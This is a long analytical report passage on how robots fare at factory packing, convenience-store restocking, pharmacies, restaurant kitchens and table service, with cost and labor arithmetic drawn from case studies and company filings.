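Siemens tested a vision-language-action model on a packing task at a plant in Erlangen, Germany (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*). The robot had to pull one transparent plastic bag, holding a cable and a manual, from a pile. It then had to push the bag into the space left in a cardboard package and make sure nothing stuck up, so that the lid would close flat.

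The team used two ordinary industrial arms with two-jaw grippers and a Physical Intelligence model already trained on other robots. They also changed the workplace a little, adding lights, fixing the box and the bin in place, and printing special fingertips for the bags.

The engineers first practiced in a laboratory, where one arm lifted the bag so that gravity settled the contents, and the other pressed everything down. Human packers shake the bag to settle the contents, but the model has no memory and couldn't keep track of a repeated motion. Packers also curl the bag to fit the space, which was too hard to do reliably by teleoperation.

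Then the team spent about two weeks at the factory and recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in all. They began with a few neatly arranged bags and made the pile more realistic in stages. Between stages they added examples of recovery from mistakes, such as a failed grasp. They moved to the next stage only when the model succeeded at least 70 percent of the time.

In the final test, the robot emptied a bin of 30 bags three times, with up to a minute for each bag. In the second and third trials, the bags were fully scrambled, as in production. The results "did not meet expectations", and Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures by type.

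| What went wrong | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents stayed on top of the product | 65% |
| The robot took more than one bag | 23% |
| The bag wasn't fully in the box | 15% |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some attempts went wrong in several ways. The success rate in the third trial was perhaps about 57 percent. Two types of failure had a share of 7.7 percent each and another had 23 percent, which fits one and three out of 13 failures, and 13 failures in 30 attempts would mean 17 successes. Twenty-six failures would fit the percentages too, but such a large drop seems unlikely after the earlier stages. At 57 percent, a worker would have to fix more than four boxes in every ten, so the robot would save little labor.

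Some failures fit Brooks's argument. In one, a cable's hook caught on the manual and the arm couldn't push it down. A person would probably feel the snag and work the cable loose. But Zhu and colleagues trace a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag, and would start by adding the second arm's camera. They would also give the model a memory, so that it could shake the bag, and let a person take over when the robot gets stuck.

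One of their suggestions does concern the robot's shape. They want to reduce the "morphology gap" between the operator's body and the robot's, because some useful movements were awkward or impossible to reproduce on the arms. For example, they suggest mounting the arms at a different angle.

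## Stocking shelves in convenience stores

Siemens could fix the cardboard box in place and keep strangers away from the arms, but in a shop, customers walk through the robot's workspace, pick things up and put them back somewhere else. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) quotes Ren Guanghui, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, on how tasks interfere with each other in such a small space. A robot that stops to restock can block the pickup counter and delay several deliveries.

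A shopkeeper has to put a toothbrush where customers will find it, while Amazon's software can put it in any bin that suits the machines. A typical Chinese convenience store carries 2,000 to 3,000 products, according to QbitAI's *老牌便利店机器人售货折戟* (2026). China National Radio (2026) reports that size, products and routines vary from shop to shop, so a robot set up for one store may need a lot of adjusting in the next.

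Each shop also has only a little of any one kind of work. *From Pixels to Shelf* (Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark, 2025) cites an estimate that filling shelves takes up more than 30 percent of store attendants' hours. But those hours are spread over drinks, bread, sweets and frozen food, and a machine that handles only one of them is idle for most of the day.

### The arm behind the drinks fridge

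Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes TX SCARA, a robot that restocks drinks fridges in Japanese convenience stores. It works in a back room, away from customers, and fills the fridge from behind while they take bottles from the front. According to *One Cool Robot*, it has an arm and a camera that travel along a rail between the stock shelves and the rear of the fridge. The rail takes the robot to every shelf, so it doesn't need legs. Software scans the fridge for gaps and uses past sales to decide what to restock. The arm then moves a bottle or can from the stock shelf into the gap, up to 1,000 times a day.

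Telexistence and the FamilyMart chain began testing the robot in one Tokyo store in November 2021, and Bloomberg reported a rollout to 300 stores the next year. By October 2025 it was in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores. Japan has roughly 56,000 convenience stores, according to The Robot Report, so the robot was in only about half a percent of them.

The robots have probably spread slowly because each one saves so little. According to The Robot Report, one robot replaces one to three hours of labor a day. If a clerk's hour costs the store $10 (a round number for illustration), the robot saves $300 to $900 a month before rent and repairs. Digit's rent of $8,500 a month would be more than nine times the upper figure.

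In 2025 Telexistence announced a partnership with Seven-Eleven Japan to develop a humanoid called Astra, which they aim to use in stores in 2029. A robot that could leave the rail and do other chores would have work for more of the day. It would also have to work among customers, which the current robot does not do.

### Sixty operators in Manila

When the arm drops a can, an operator in the Philippines recovers it using a virtual-reality headset and joysticks, so nobody in the shop has to stop serving customers. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* reprints part of an investigation by the news site Rest of World, which found that around 60 people in a Manila office watch the robots around the clock for a company called Astro Robotics. According to Slashdot's summary of the same investigation, the operators step in about 4 percent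 of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month.

NVIDIA, whose technology the system uses, reported in an older blog post that the robot restocked drinks on its own more than 98 percent of the time. The two figures may measure different things, since "4 percent of the time" could refer to minutes or to drinks. If it refers to drinks, a robot that moves 1,000 a day needs help 40 times. If each time took a minute, a clerk would spend 40 minutes a day helping the robot, often while customers were waiting to pay.

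Remote help is much cheaper. The 60 operators together earn $15,000 to $19,000 a month, or about $50 to $63 for each of 300 stores, before the cost of supervisors, headsets and an office. If they work 40-hour weeks, about 14 are on duty at any time, each responsible for some 20 robots.

The saving looks smaller in hours. Sixty operators on 40-hour weeks work about 340 hours a day on average, while 300 robots save 300 to 900 hours of shop work a day. The operators therefore work at least a third as many hours as the robots save, and possibly just as many. They spend much of that time watching, so the same team could perhaps cover more stores. But with 60 operators for 300 robots, much of the saving would come from paying Manila wages instead of Tokyo ones.

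The operators may also be helping to automate their own jobs. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that Telexistence collects data from their interventions and announced in June 2025 that it was passing the data to Physical Intelligence, with the aim of fully automating the remote work.

### Pharmacies and kiosks in China

Chinese companies have put more human-like robots into shops, usually with two arms on a wheeled base. The best known is the G1 from Galbot, a Beijing company founded in 2023. Galbot opened its first robot pharmacy in December 2024. Medservice describes sites of 30 to 50 square meters that hold 5,000 to 6,000 products, which makes them more like small warehouses than shops. The robot takes medicines from the shelves and hands orders to couriers, including at night.

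In mid-2025, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Galbot banks on Sim2Real for expansion* (2025) reported that Galbot's robots were running more than ten Beijing pharmacies "without human intervention". According to Medservice, however, the robot picks up items with more than 95 percent accuracy, tries again up to three times if it fails, and then a support worker comes. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, all four would fail about once in 160,000 orders, and Galbot would hardly need the worker. But if the robot fails to pick up a box once, it will probably fail with that box again. BOL News' *China deploys first AI robot pharmacist in Beijing* gives the developers' own success rate for grasping and handling medicines as 99.5 percent. How often the worker has to come matters more for the pharmacy's costs than this success rate.

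Galbot also sells drinks from kiosks. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026) describes a 9-square-meter capsule with one robot as its "sole employee". A QbitAI reporter visited a kiosk of about the same size in Beijing, whose maker the article doesn't name, and found a person on duty from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. That person restocked the shelves, charged the robot and reported faults, which technicians tried to fix remotely. People had to line up the bottles in advance, because the robot got stuck if one was crooked or missing. The robot took more than 20 seconds to bring a drink to the window.

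An industry insider told QbitAI that such a kiosk costs close to one million yuan, or about $140,000. Another robot shop reportedly took in 21,000 yuan in a week around the May 2026 holiday. At that rate, a year's sales would roughly equal the price of the kiosk, before paying for stock, the site and the attendant. A vending machine also sells a few dozen kinds of drink, and it needs no attendant.

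QbitAI also found a robot behind the counter of an ordinary convenience store. It fetched only drinks and chewing gum, because its two-jaw grippers needed firm packaging. A tester said that soft packets called for a dexterous hand, which cost too much for this job, and that the slow robot would get in the staff's way if it roamed the store. Handling soft packets is one of the few shop tasks where a more human-like hand would clearly help. Adjustments had cut the robot's time per order from nearly a minute to between ten and twenty seconds.

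Many of these robots are there for reasons other than saving labor, so the number of robot shops is a poor guide to whether they make money. Jia Chuan, a former sales manager at the robot maker UBTech, told QbitAI that tourist sites and landmarks account for 60 to 70 percent of the kiosks, since a robot draws a crowd. TMTPost concludes that makers currently put robots in shops mainly to collect training data.

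In March 2025, Hongqi Chain, a large convenience store company in Sichuan, announced a robot that would sell goods without staff. It ended the project in July 2026. A person close to the company told QbitAI that the robot struggled with complicated packaging and kept dropping cold glass bottles that were wet with condensation in summer. The aisles were also narrower than in the laboratory and had people in them. Hongqi probably spent only about 2.8 million yuan, so a better-funded team might have got further. Yicai reported that the company would instead expand its 24-hour stores with remote attendants. Those stores don't need a robot to pick up goods, because customers can take them off the shelf themselves.

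### Six robots in Shanghai

On November 2 and 3, 2026, AgiBot ran six of its G2 robots for 24 hours in a working convenience store in Shanghai and streamed it live. The G2 has a torso and two arms on wheels. AgiBot divided up the jobs and graded the results itself, and it counted 1,730 tasks.

| Job | Tasks | AgiBot's verdict on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 | Passed |
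| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 | Passed |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed |
| Making coffee | 147 | Passed |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed |

During the test, the organizers deliberately mixed ordinary and sugar-free cola, moved the chewing gum and blocked aisles with people and boxes, according to Łysoń's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026). The accounts Łysoń cites say the robots could pick out the right products and get around the obstacles, though they also made mistakes. The hot-food robot passed despite occasionally dropping corn cobs. During the night shift, the cleaning robot came across a full trash can, left its route and went out of the store, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

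The robot that failed at shelf work had the job closest to ordinary stocking. AgiBot found that it seldom started work on its own and couldn't keep up with the store's pace. The robot's 277 tasks include both inspection rounds and restocking, so the number of goods it shelved is unknown.

Greetings and customer service made up 39.5 percent of all the tasks. The six robots did 1,047 other tasks in 24 hours, or about 44 an hour between them. The rate doesn't show their top speed, since customers decide how many coffees to order. The trial also did little to test whether one robot could do many chores, because AgiBot gave each robot a narrow role.

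Ren told reporters that the team tracked how often a person had to take over. AgiBot did not publish full figures on takeovers, downtime or cost, and Łysoń notes that a livestream doesn't prove the robots worked without charging breaks or an operator's help. The trial is good evidence that wheeled robots can do a range of shop tasks among real customers, but poor evidence of how many clerks they could replace.

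### A supermarket after closing time

Peron and colleagues published more complete figures for a harder kind of stocking, placing goods on open supermarket shelves. They used Hello Robot's Stretch 3, a slim wheeled robot with a single telescopic arm and a gripper. It is unrelated to Boston Dynamics' truck unloader, also called Stretch. They tested it in a laboratory mock-up set up like a supermarket at night, with the lights on and no customers.

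The robot started with a cart of goods already near the shelf. It photographed the cart, and software separated the objects in the picture and identified the right product. The arm tracked that product with its camera and gripped it from the side. The robot then looked up the product's place in the planogram, the store's map of what belongs on which shelf, and lowered the item until its sensors detected contact.

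To place goods accurately, the robot had to measure its position to within a few centimeters. Its laser scanner couldn't measure anything closer than 20 centimeters, and the shelf was about 10 centimeters away, so the team slid small printed markers into the shelf's price-label rails for the camera to read. Customers would hardly notice the markers, and staff could install each one in seconds, so adapting the store this way takes very little work.

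The robot succeeded in 98.3 percent of 724 stocking operations. It completed over 87 percent of the 70 tasks, each about ten items long, without an error. This is close to the rate of about 84 percent expected for ten items in a row if errors were independent. Eight of the nine failed tasks were partial failures. In the ninth, the robot lost sight of its marker and a person had to step in. All the picking errors involved products for which the team had not trained a dedicated recognition model.

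Speed was the bigger problem. The robot took 68.2 seconds per item, and people are about ten times faster. Peron and colleagues assume a price of $25,000 and a life of 5,000 hours, or $5 an hour before maintenance. At the robot's speed, that comes to:

$5 × 68.2 / 3,600 = about 9.5 cents per item

At $25 an hour, a person ten times as fast as the robot costs about 4.7 cents per item. The robot handled only cans and small boxes. It left 3 centimeters between boxes to make room for its fingers, while a store would leave about 3 millimeters. Peron and colleagues attribute roughly 80 percent of the speed gap to the hardware, so a better body would help, but the task doesn't require legs.

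In another test, a person steered the robot throughout. This was faster than letting the robot work alone but slower than stocking by hand, and it cost more than either because the shop would pay for both a robot and an operator. The operators in Manila cost little because each one looks after many robots and helps only when something goes wrong.

### Noticing the gap

Noticing empty spaces on a shelf doesn't require hands. A camera can photograph the shelf, and software can compare the picture with the planogram (the planned shelf layout) to find products that are missing, misplaced or wrongly priced.

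Walmart tried automating this step alone, with robots from the company Bossa Nova that rolled through the aisles photographing shelves. Peron and colleagues describe them as effective at monitoring stock. Walmart ended the contract in 2020, when it had the robots in about 500 stores. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that employees who walked the aisles collecting online orders were already finding many of the same problems. Walmart could therefore get much of the same information without the robots, at little extra cost.

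Other retailers continued with similar machines. The American supermarket chain Schnucks and the warehouse club BJ's, for example, adopted Tally, a scanning robot from Simbe Robotics. Fixed cameras also eliminate the travel. A scanning robot covers a whole store with one set of cameras but records each shelf only when it passes. A fixed camera records one stretch of shelf all day, so a store needs many of them. Fixed cameras are probably better for a small shop, which has few shelves and little room in the aisles.

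Either system saves a worker some trips to check the shelves or fetch a forgotten product, but the worker still has to carry the goods.

### What a remote operator changes

Human help makes the word "autonomous" hard to interpret. The Beijing kiosk robot fetched bottles by itself, but only after a person had lined them up. In KrASIA's *Galbot’s humanoid robots do the boring stuff, and that’s the point*, Galbot mentions training on some teleoperation data from its shops, so people have at times steered robots there, although TMTPost describes the G1 as needing no remote control. In a press release about a robot competition, Galbot (2025) said that most of the 22 teams relied on remote control and its own did not. A shopkeeper would learn more from an intervention rate that counts remote help, visits and preparation than from the word "autonomous".

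A remote operator is also a safeguard, but a slow one. If TX SCARA drops a can, it can wait in the back room until an operator in Manila is free. But a robot carrying hot coffee past a child has to stop safely by itself, even when an operator is watching, because the operator could respond too late. The operator can then sort out what happened.

Cameras on the shop floor also raise privacy questions, far fewer of which arise behind a fridge. A remote operator helping a robot on the shop floor may see customers' faces and what they are buying, which in a pharmacy can reveal an illness. The video may also cross a border, as it does between Tokyo and Manila. Even without an operator, the Beijing kiosk robot singled people out by their clothes, calling one passerby the friend in the red hat.

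Responsibility also gets harder to trace. If an operator in Manila makes a robot knock over a shelf in Tokyo, the shop, Telexistence and Astro Robotics could each be partly responsible. Pharmacies have a clearer starting point, because the law already assigns responsibility for medicines. BOL News reports that the company operating a G1 must hold a pharmaceutical distribution permit. In the Beijing drugstore that CGTN (2026) covered, licensed pharmacists still review prescriptions and advise patients while the robot handles the boxes.

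## Restaurant kitchens: a bowl-making machine and a robot arm at the fryer

Shop robots mostly pick up sealed packages. Kitchen robots also have to move shredded cabbage, hot rice and loose fries, which are much harder to grip. The Infinite Kitchen, a machine that assembles salads and grain bowls, avoids gripping food by dropping the ingredients into a moving bowl from above.

### How the machine fills a bowl

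The startup Spyce began developing the technology in 2015. The American salad chain Sweetgreen bought Spyce in 2021 and opened its first restaurant with an Infinite Kitchen in 2023. In December 2025 Sweetgreen sold Spyce to Wonder, which makes food for several restaurant brands in one kitchen. Wonder calls its redesigned version the Infinite Makeline.

Sweetgreen still prepares many of its ingredients fresh in each restaurant. Staff wash, chop and cook them, then load the machine's dispensers above the line.

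When an order arrives from the counter, an app or a kiosk, software turns it into a list of ingredients and portions. An empty bowl travels along the line, and the dispenser for each listed ingredient releases its portion. A turntable spins the bowl as the food drops, spreading the ingredients around, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). A worker then adds the finishing touches and hands the order over.

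Wonder's main change was a single dispenser design that can handle many kinds of food. Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026) reports that the version in Midtown Manhattan uses 68 ingredients and makes salads, poke, burrito bowls and other dishes for six of Wonder's brands. A bowl with a complicated recipe can go through the line more than once. Sauces are still a weak point, and Wonder is looking at ways to automate more of them.

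The bowl-making machine replaces the reaching, scooping and portioning that a worker does at a counter. It has no arms. It also doesn't need cameras to recognize ingredients, because staff have already put each one in the right dispenser.

### Five hundred bowls an hour

Wonder says the line can make up to 500 bowls an hour and that the average order is ready in under three minutes. One bowl every 7.2 seconds is possible only because the line works on many at once. If both figures held at the same time, the number of bowls in progress would be:

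500 bowls per hour × 3 minutes = 25 bowls

A worker makes 30 to 45 bowls an hour by hand, so the machine's top speed of 500 an hour equals that of 11 to 17 people. No restaurant would save that many workers, because few sell 500 bowls in any hour and people still do the preparation and finishing. Bowls that need a second pass also take up two places on the line.

Suppose a restaurant sells $2.8 million of food a year at $16 an order, or about 480 orders a day. The machine could assemble those in an hour and would be nearly idle the rest of the time. But many customers come at once at lunch, and a rush of 150 bowls an hour would take four or five people working by hand. The machine is useful mainly because it covers those peaks without extra staff.

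Wonder also reports 99.99 percent uptime across the six brands. In a week of 14-hour days, that would allow about 35 seconds of stoppage, so the figure probably leaves out cleaning, refilling and brief jams. Wonder's founder, Marc Lore, has said that the machine makes no errors. Neither claim comes with a count of how often staff step in.

### What Sweetgreen gained

Sweetgreen has run the machines longer than Wonder has, and it has to report to shareholders. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K*, 30 of its 281 restaurants had one at the end of 2025. In February 2026, 32 restaurants had one.

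On a call with investors that month, chief executive Jonathan Neman said that established restaurants with the machine had higher annual sales than comparable conventional ones. Neman also put the labor savings at more than 700 basis points, as MarketBeat reported. That means labor took up at least seven cents less of every dollar of sales. At the $2.8 million restaurant:

7% × $2.8 million = $196,000 a year

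At $25 an hour, the labor savings equal about 21 hours of work a day, or between two and three full shifts. In 2024 Sweetgreen put the extra cost of building a restaurant with the machine at $450,000 to $550,000. At $500,000, the savings would repay that cost in about two and a half years, not counting maintenance. A restaurant with sales of $1.5 million would need nearly five years.

The machine may not account for all of the saving. Every restaurant needs a manager and somebody to open up in the morning, so a busier one spends a smaller share of its sales on labor whatever equipment it has. Sweetgreen also chose where to put the machines and may have picked good locations. Even so, seven percentage points is a lot in a business with thin margins, and Sweetgreen kept ordering the machines after it sold the company that makes them.

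Sweetgreen is more cautious in its annual report than on the investor call. It warns that it has limited experience with the format, that the savings may not appear, and that a serious breakdown could force a restaurant to close. A conventional salad counter can keep serving when it loses a worker, but a restaurant with a single automated line has no obvious backup. Sweetgreen also expects to pay more over time for equipment, spare parts, software and support.

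### Why it sold the machine

Sweetgreen received $100 million in cash and Wonder shares with an implied value of $86.4 million (Sweetgreen, 2025). It had paid about $70 million for Spyce, though it then spent more on development.

The sale came after three quarters of falling sales at restaurants that had been open for at least a year. Restaurant Dive reported that Sweetgreen lost $36 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone. If each of the 30 machines saved $196,000 a year, together they would save about $1.5 million a quarter, or 4 percent of that loss. A better salad line couldn't make up for the lost customers, and paying engineers to improve it was expensive for a chain of 281 restaurants.

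Sweetgreen kept a permanent, royalty-free license to use the technology in its own restaurants, and Wonder agreed to supply and maintain the machines. Sweetgreen no longer has to pay to develop them, but it now depends on Wonder, which may also sell them to Sweetgreen's competitors, subject to some restrictions.

Sweetgreen has since slowed its growth. Restaurant Business' *Sweetgreen wanted to reach 1,000 units by the end of the decade* (2026) reports that it expected to open 15 restaurants in 2026, about half of them with the machine, after opening 35 the year before. Same-store sales fell again in the third quarter of 2026, when an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness often spread on fresh produce, kept customers away. They rose in October, according to Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026).

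Wonder can keep a machine busier by running several menus on it, such as salads at lunch and burrito bowls at dinner. It says this will help it open in less dense suburbs where restaurants weren't profitable before. Kroger's half-empty warehouses are a reason to doubt this. Six brands in one kitchen may bring in enough orders, but Wonder had the new version in only one location when it said this.

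In June 2026 PYMNTS cited reports of 50 to 100 installations planned for 2027. By September Wonder was promising "tens of locations" in the Northeast, the Washington area and Texas, which could be the same plan stated more vaguely or a smaller one. The $186.4 million purchase works out at about $1.9 million per installation if there are 100, or $3.7 million if there are 50, excluding the cost of building the machines. Wonder needs to put the machine in hundreds of kitchens, or sell it to others, to make the purchase cost per installation small.

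### Flippy at the fryer

Miso Robotics, a company in Pasadena, California, took the opposite approach and put a robot arm into kitchens built for people. Its robot, Flippy, first flipped burgers. Miso then moved it to the fryer, because even busy restaurants cook a modest number of burgers, while many serve fries with almost everything.

A worker puts frozen food into Flippy's input bins. Cameras identify the food as fries, onion rings or chicken, and software sets the cooking time and the order of the batches. The arm hangs from an overhead rail and moves the baskets in and out of the oil. The current version can fry and portion more than 40 menu items, according to *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026). Miso says it takes over 90 percent of the work at the fry station, but somebody still has to fill the bins, serve the food and clean up.

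Frying is a good job to automate because burns are common and, according to Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, fry cooks are among the hardest workers to keep. But Flippy competes with the many commercial fryers that already have a timer and a motor to lift the basket when the food is done. These fryers automate the timing without an arm, a rail or a camera, though a person still has to fill and empty the baskets.

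Flippy costs a restaurant about $5,000 a month. That would pay for 200 hours of work at $25 an hour, so the robot has to save more than six and a half hours of work a day for labor savings alone to cover the rent. Hull says it can produce twice as much as a cook. Miso believes one Flippy could improve a restaurant's margin by more than $100,000 a year through faster service and savings on labor, oil and wasted food. If Miso hasn't already subtracted the $60,000 annual rent, the restaurant keeps about $40,000.

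In March 2026 Miso said its robots had fried more than five million baskets (Fast Casual, *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets*, 2026). If 15 robots had worked every day for four years, each would have fried about 230 baskets a day. A worker spending one minute on each basket would need less than four hours a day. The real number of working days is unknown, and the robot may save time in other ways, but the average site probably didn't fry enough for labor savings to cover $5,000 a month.

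### Fourteen robots

In October 2023 White Castle, a burger chain with about 350 restaurants, announced that it intended to put Flippy in nearly a third of them, which would take about 115 robots. At the end of 2025 Miso Robotics had 14 in service, at White Castle and a smaller customer called Insert Coin, according to its *Form 1-A POS* (2026), a document for prospective investors. Two years earlier it had reported 17.

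The same filing lists seven long-term customer agreements. Three were with the burger brand CaliBurger, and Miso removed all three robots in the last months of 2024. One had been in a showroom restaurant that Miso always meant to be temporary. The other four agreements were still in effect, though two of the customers had signed only in the second half of 2025 and did not yet have a robot.

Jack in the Box tried Flippy under a separate pilot agreement. Miso removed the chain's only robot in November 2025, but the March announcement still listed Jack in the Box among the chains where Miso had deployed the system. Miso says it wanted to stop running pilots that typically lasted about two years, and will now offer short ones that lead quickly to more robots. That change is sensible, but a chain that liked the robot could have moved from the pilot to a larger order.

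The third version of Flippy, released in 2025, addresses some of the reasons chains may have hesitated. Miso says it is half the size of the previous version and twice as fast. Republic's *Third Generation’s the Charm* quotes the company as saying that installation now takes a few hours overnight instead of a couple of days. Restaurants pay nothing up front and can own the robot at the end of a long contract. Hull also says an arm that cost $80,000 to produce five years ago now costs 80 percent less, or about $16,000.

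Miso says the new robot is far more reliable and has software that detects and fixes some faults by itself, but the company has not published uptime or intervention rates. In June 2026 it said Flippy was operating in seven states but declined to say how many of the robots were in use.

### The accounts

Miso raises money from small investors, so it has to publish accounts, which most makers of kitchen robots don't.

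| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $492,570 | $384,676 | $514,798 |
| Cost of that revenue | $1,254,846 | $1,625,972 | $1,426,907 |
| Net loss | $24.5 million | $20.9 million | $19.5 million |

The 2025 figures come from Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026), and the earlier ones from its *Form C-AR* (2025). Hull attributed the weak 2024 revenue to work on the new version. Revenue recovered in 2025, but Miso still spent nearly three dollars for every dollar that customers paid, not counting research, marketing or office staff.

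Fourteen robots at $5,000 a month would bring in $840,000 a year. Averaged over 14 robots and 12 months, actual revenue was about $3,100 per robot per month, so some customers probably paid less or had their robots for only part of the year. Direct costs were about $102,000 per robot, which should fall as Miso installs more because some of those costs don't grow with each new robot.

Miso would need about 325 more robots, each rented for $60,000 a year, to cover its $19.5 million loss, even if the robots cost nothing to build or service. Installing them in a third of White Castle's restaurants would provide about a third of that number. Miso's auditor included a going-concern note in its report, which is a warning that a company may not be able to stay in business without new money.

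| | Infinite Kitchen | Flippy |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Designed around the machine | Built for people |
| In use | 32 at Sweetgreen, February 2026 | 14, end of 2025 |
| Cost to the restaurant | About $500,000 extra to build | About $5,000 a month |
| Company's claimed benefit | More than 7% of sales in labor | More than $100,000 a year in all |
| Published intervention rate | None | None |

Ajay Agrawal, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto, argues that restaurants need to redesign the whole system to benefit from robots. One large machine in a tight kitchen can get in people's way. Flippy's record fits this argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that frying is one station among several and in many restaurants doesn't keep a person busy for a whole shift. The bowl machine, by contrast, takes over the main task of Sweetgreen's staff at lunch.

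### Zume, Creator and Kernel

Robot restaurants have failed often enough that the causes matter. Zume, founded in 2015, set out to automate pizza from dough to delivery. Its robots helped make the pizzas, and ovens inside delivery vans baked them on the way. QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026) attributes part of the failure to a technical problem, the difficulty of cooking in a moving vehicle. Zume turned to licensing its technology in 2018 and raised $375 million from the investment firm SoftBank, but struggled to earn revenue. It left the pizza business for compostable packaging in 2020 and shut down in 2023.

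Miso bought Zume's patents and software in 2026 and plans to make a pizza robot without the vans. Hull says the technology was "fantastic" but the market wasn't ready. He has an obvious reason to think so, since Miso had just bought the technology. Still, a company can fail at baking pizza in a moving van even if its machine spreads sauce well.

The burger machine at Creator, a restaurant that opened in San Francisco in 2018, is a clearer example of one that worked. It ground the beef, sliced the tomatoes, toasted the bun and assembled a burger that sold for about $6, while customers watched. The pandemic closed the dining room, and Creator never grew into a chain.

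A single restaurant can't easily pay for a machine like that. Suppose development costs $20 million and one restaurant sells 500 burgers a day for five years:

$20 million / (500 × 365 × 5) = about $22 per burger

If 100 restaurants used the same machine and recipe, the same development would cost 22 cents per burger. Creator needed a chain to pay for the machine, but it had only one restaurant to show that a chain was worth building.

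Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan that used an industrial robot arm to prepare dishes, closed within a year of opening, and its owners turned it into a sandwich shop with more human workers. The closure is weak evidence about the arm, because a new restaurant can also fail if too few customers like its menu. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, says many such machines are technically possible and the main question is whether they are worth the money.

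### When the restaurant is the machine

Unlike the Infinite Kitchen, a food kiosk needs no restaurant around it. The customer orders on a screen, the machine heats the food, and a hatch or drawer delivers it. No cook has to be there, but workers elsewhere prepare the ingredients, and someone has to visit to restock and clean.

Pizza is well suited to automation because it is flat, a factory can prepare it in advance, and it then needs only an oven. In August 2026 the restaurant chain California Pizza Kitchen announced plans for 1,000 automated kiosks in airports, universities and hospitals, according to VendingMarketWatch's *California Pizza Kitchen taps T-ROC for national kiosk expansion* (2026). Two earlier pizza kiosk companies, Piestro and Basil Street, have failed, as has Picnic, which made a pizza-topping robot.

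Airports and hospitals are sensible places to try pizza kiosks again, because people there get hungry at night and can't easily go elsewhere. Staffing a counter with one worker around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which costs $4,200 at $25 an hour, however few pizzas sell. A kiosk avoids most of that cost, though a broken one may stay shut until a technician arrives. Like the vending machines that came long before it, a kiosk doesn't need a human shape to sell food at all hours.

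Another way to simplify the restaurant is to move the work to a factory. Chef Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents robot arms that fill meal trays on production lines. The company says they had handled more than 120 million servings by October 2026. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports that one customer, Café Spice, doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut the excess food in its trays by 67 percent. Another, Amy's Kitchen, reported a 17 percent gain in labor productivity. These are the customers' own results, and makers tend to publicize their best ones. A factory runs the same station for hours, so the arm has steadier work than a restaurant fryer can often provide.

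### Trays on wheels

In the dining room, the most common robot is a set of shelves on wheels. The Chinese companies Pudu and Keenon and the American company Bear Robotics make these robots. Kitchen staff put the plates on the shelves and choose a table number. The robot steers itself to the table with laser scanners or cameras, and a server or the customers lift the plates off.

As with Amazon's drive units, the machine travels across the floor and people do the grasping and placing. This works because restaurant floors are mostly flat and the seated customer can unload the machine.

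Pudu and Keenon each say they have shipped more than 100,000 robots, though those totals include robots for cleaning, hotels and other work. Skylark, a Japanese restaurant group, put about 3,000 of Pudu's cat-faced BellaBots into some 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022. That is an average of between one and two per restaurant, so the robots help servers rather than replace them. No humanoid maker has delivered nearly as many robots to restaurants.

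Not every chain liked them. Chili's, an American chain, tested Bear's robot and stopped expanding the trial in 2022, after staff complained that it was slow and got in the way. Some of the slowness is hard to avoid. A robot carrying soup has to brake gently, and its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking)

A robot moving at one meter a second and braking gently, at one meter per second squared, needs half a meter to stop. At half that speed it needs about 13 centimeters. The slower speed makes more sense in a narrow aisle with children and chair legs, but a busy server walks much faster.

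### Humanoids as waiters

A tray robot can't put a plate on the table, pour a drink or collect dirty dishes, which leaves work for a robot with arms. In 2025 Keenon introduced the XMAN-R1, which has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, and has demonstrated it serving popcorn and drinks. Robot.com's R-noid, also on wheels, packs orders in the kitchen, where customers don't get in its way.

Other humanoids entertain restaurant customers by greeting them at the door, dancing and posing for photographs. This may be worth the cost if diners come to see the robot, but it is little evidence that a humanoid can serve food, because a dance follows the same steps every time, while a waiter has to notice things like an elbow, a handbag or a glass near the edge of the table.

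In March 2026, a humanoid dancing beside a table at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked tableware about while employees struggled to hold it back. Haidilao said that the robot had not malfunctioned, and that staff had brought it close to the table at a diner's request, where it didn't have enough room. If so, that is more worrying than a fault, because a working robot should stop when its arms touch a table or a person. The danger is greater at a hot-pot restaurant, where diners sit around a pan of boiling broth.

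A tray carrier is easier to make safe because it has no arms and can simply stop its wheels. A robot with arms also has to limit their force and speed.

Clearing tables would be the most useful job for such a robot because it requires a lot of both walking and grasping. It is also hard, and was one of the two jobs that AgiBot's robots failed at in the Shanghai convenience store.

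## Taking orders and payment without a robot

Unlike clearing a table, taking an order or a payment requires almost no work by hand, apart from counting cash, so software can do it with a screen, a camera or a loudspeaker. Self-checkouts shift scanning and payment to the customer. Amazon tried to remove the checkout altogether, with shops where nobody scans anything. At drive-throughs, voice systems talk to customers in place of an employee.

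### Drivers who pump their own gas

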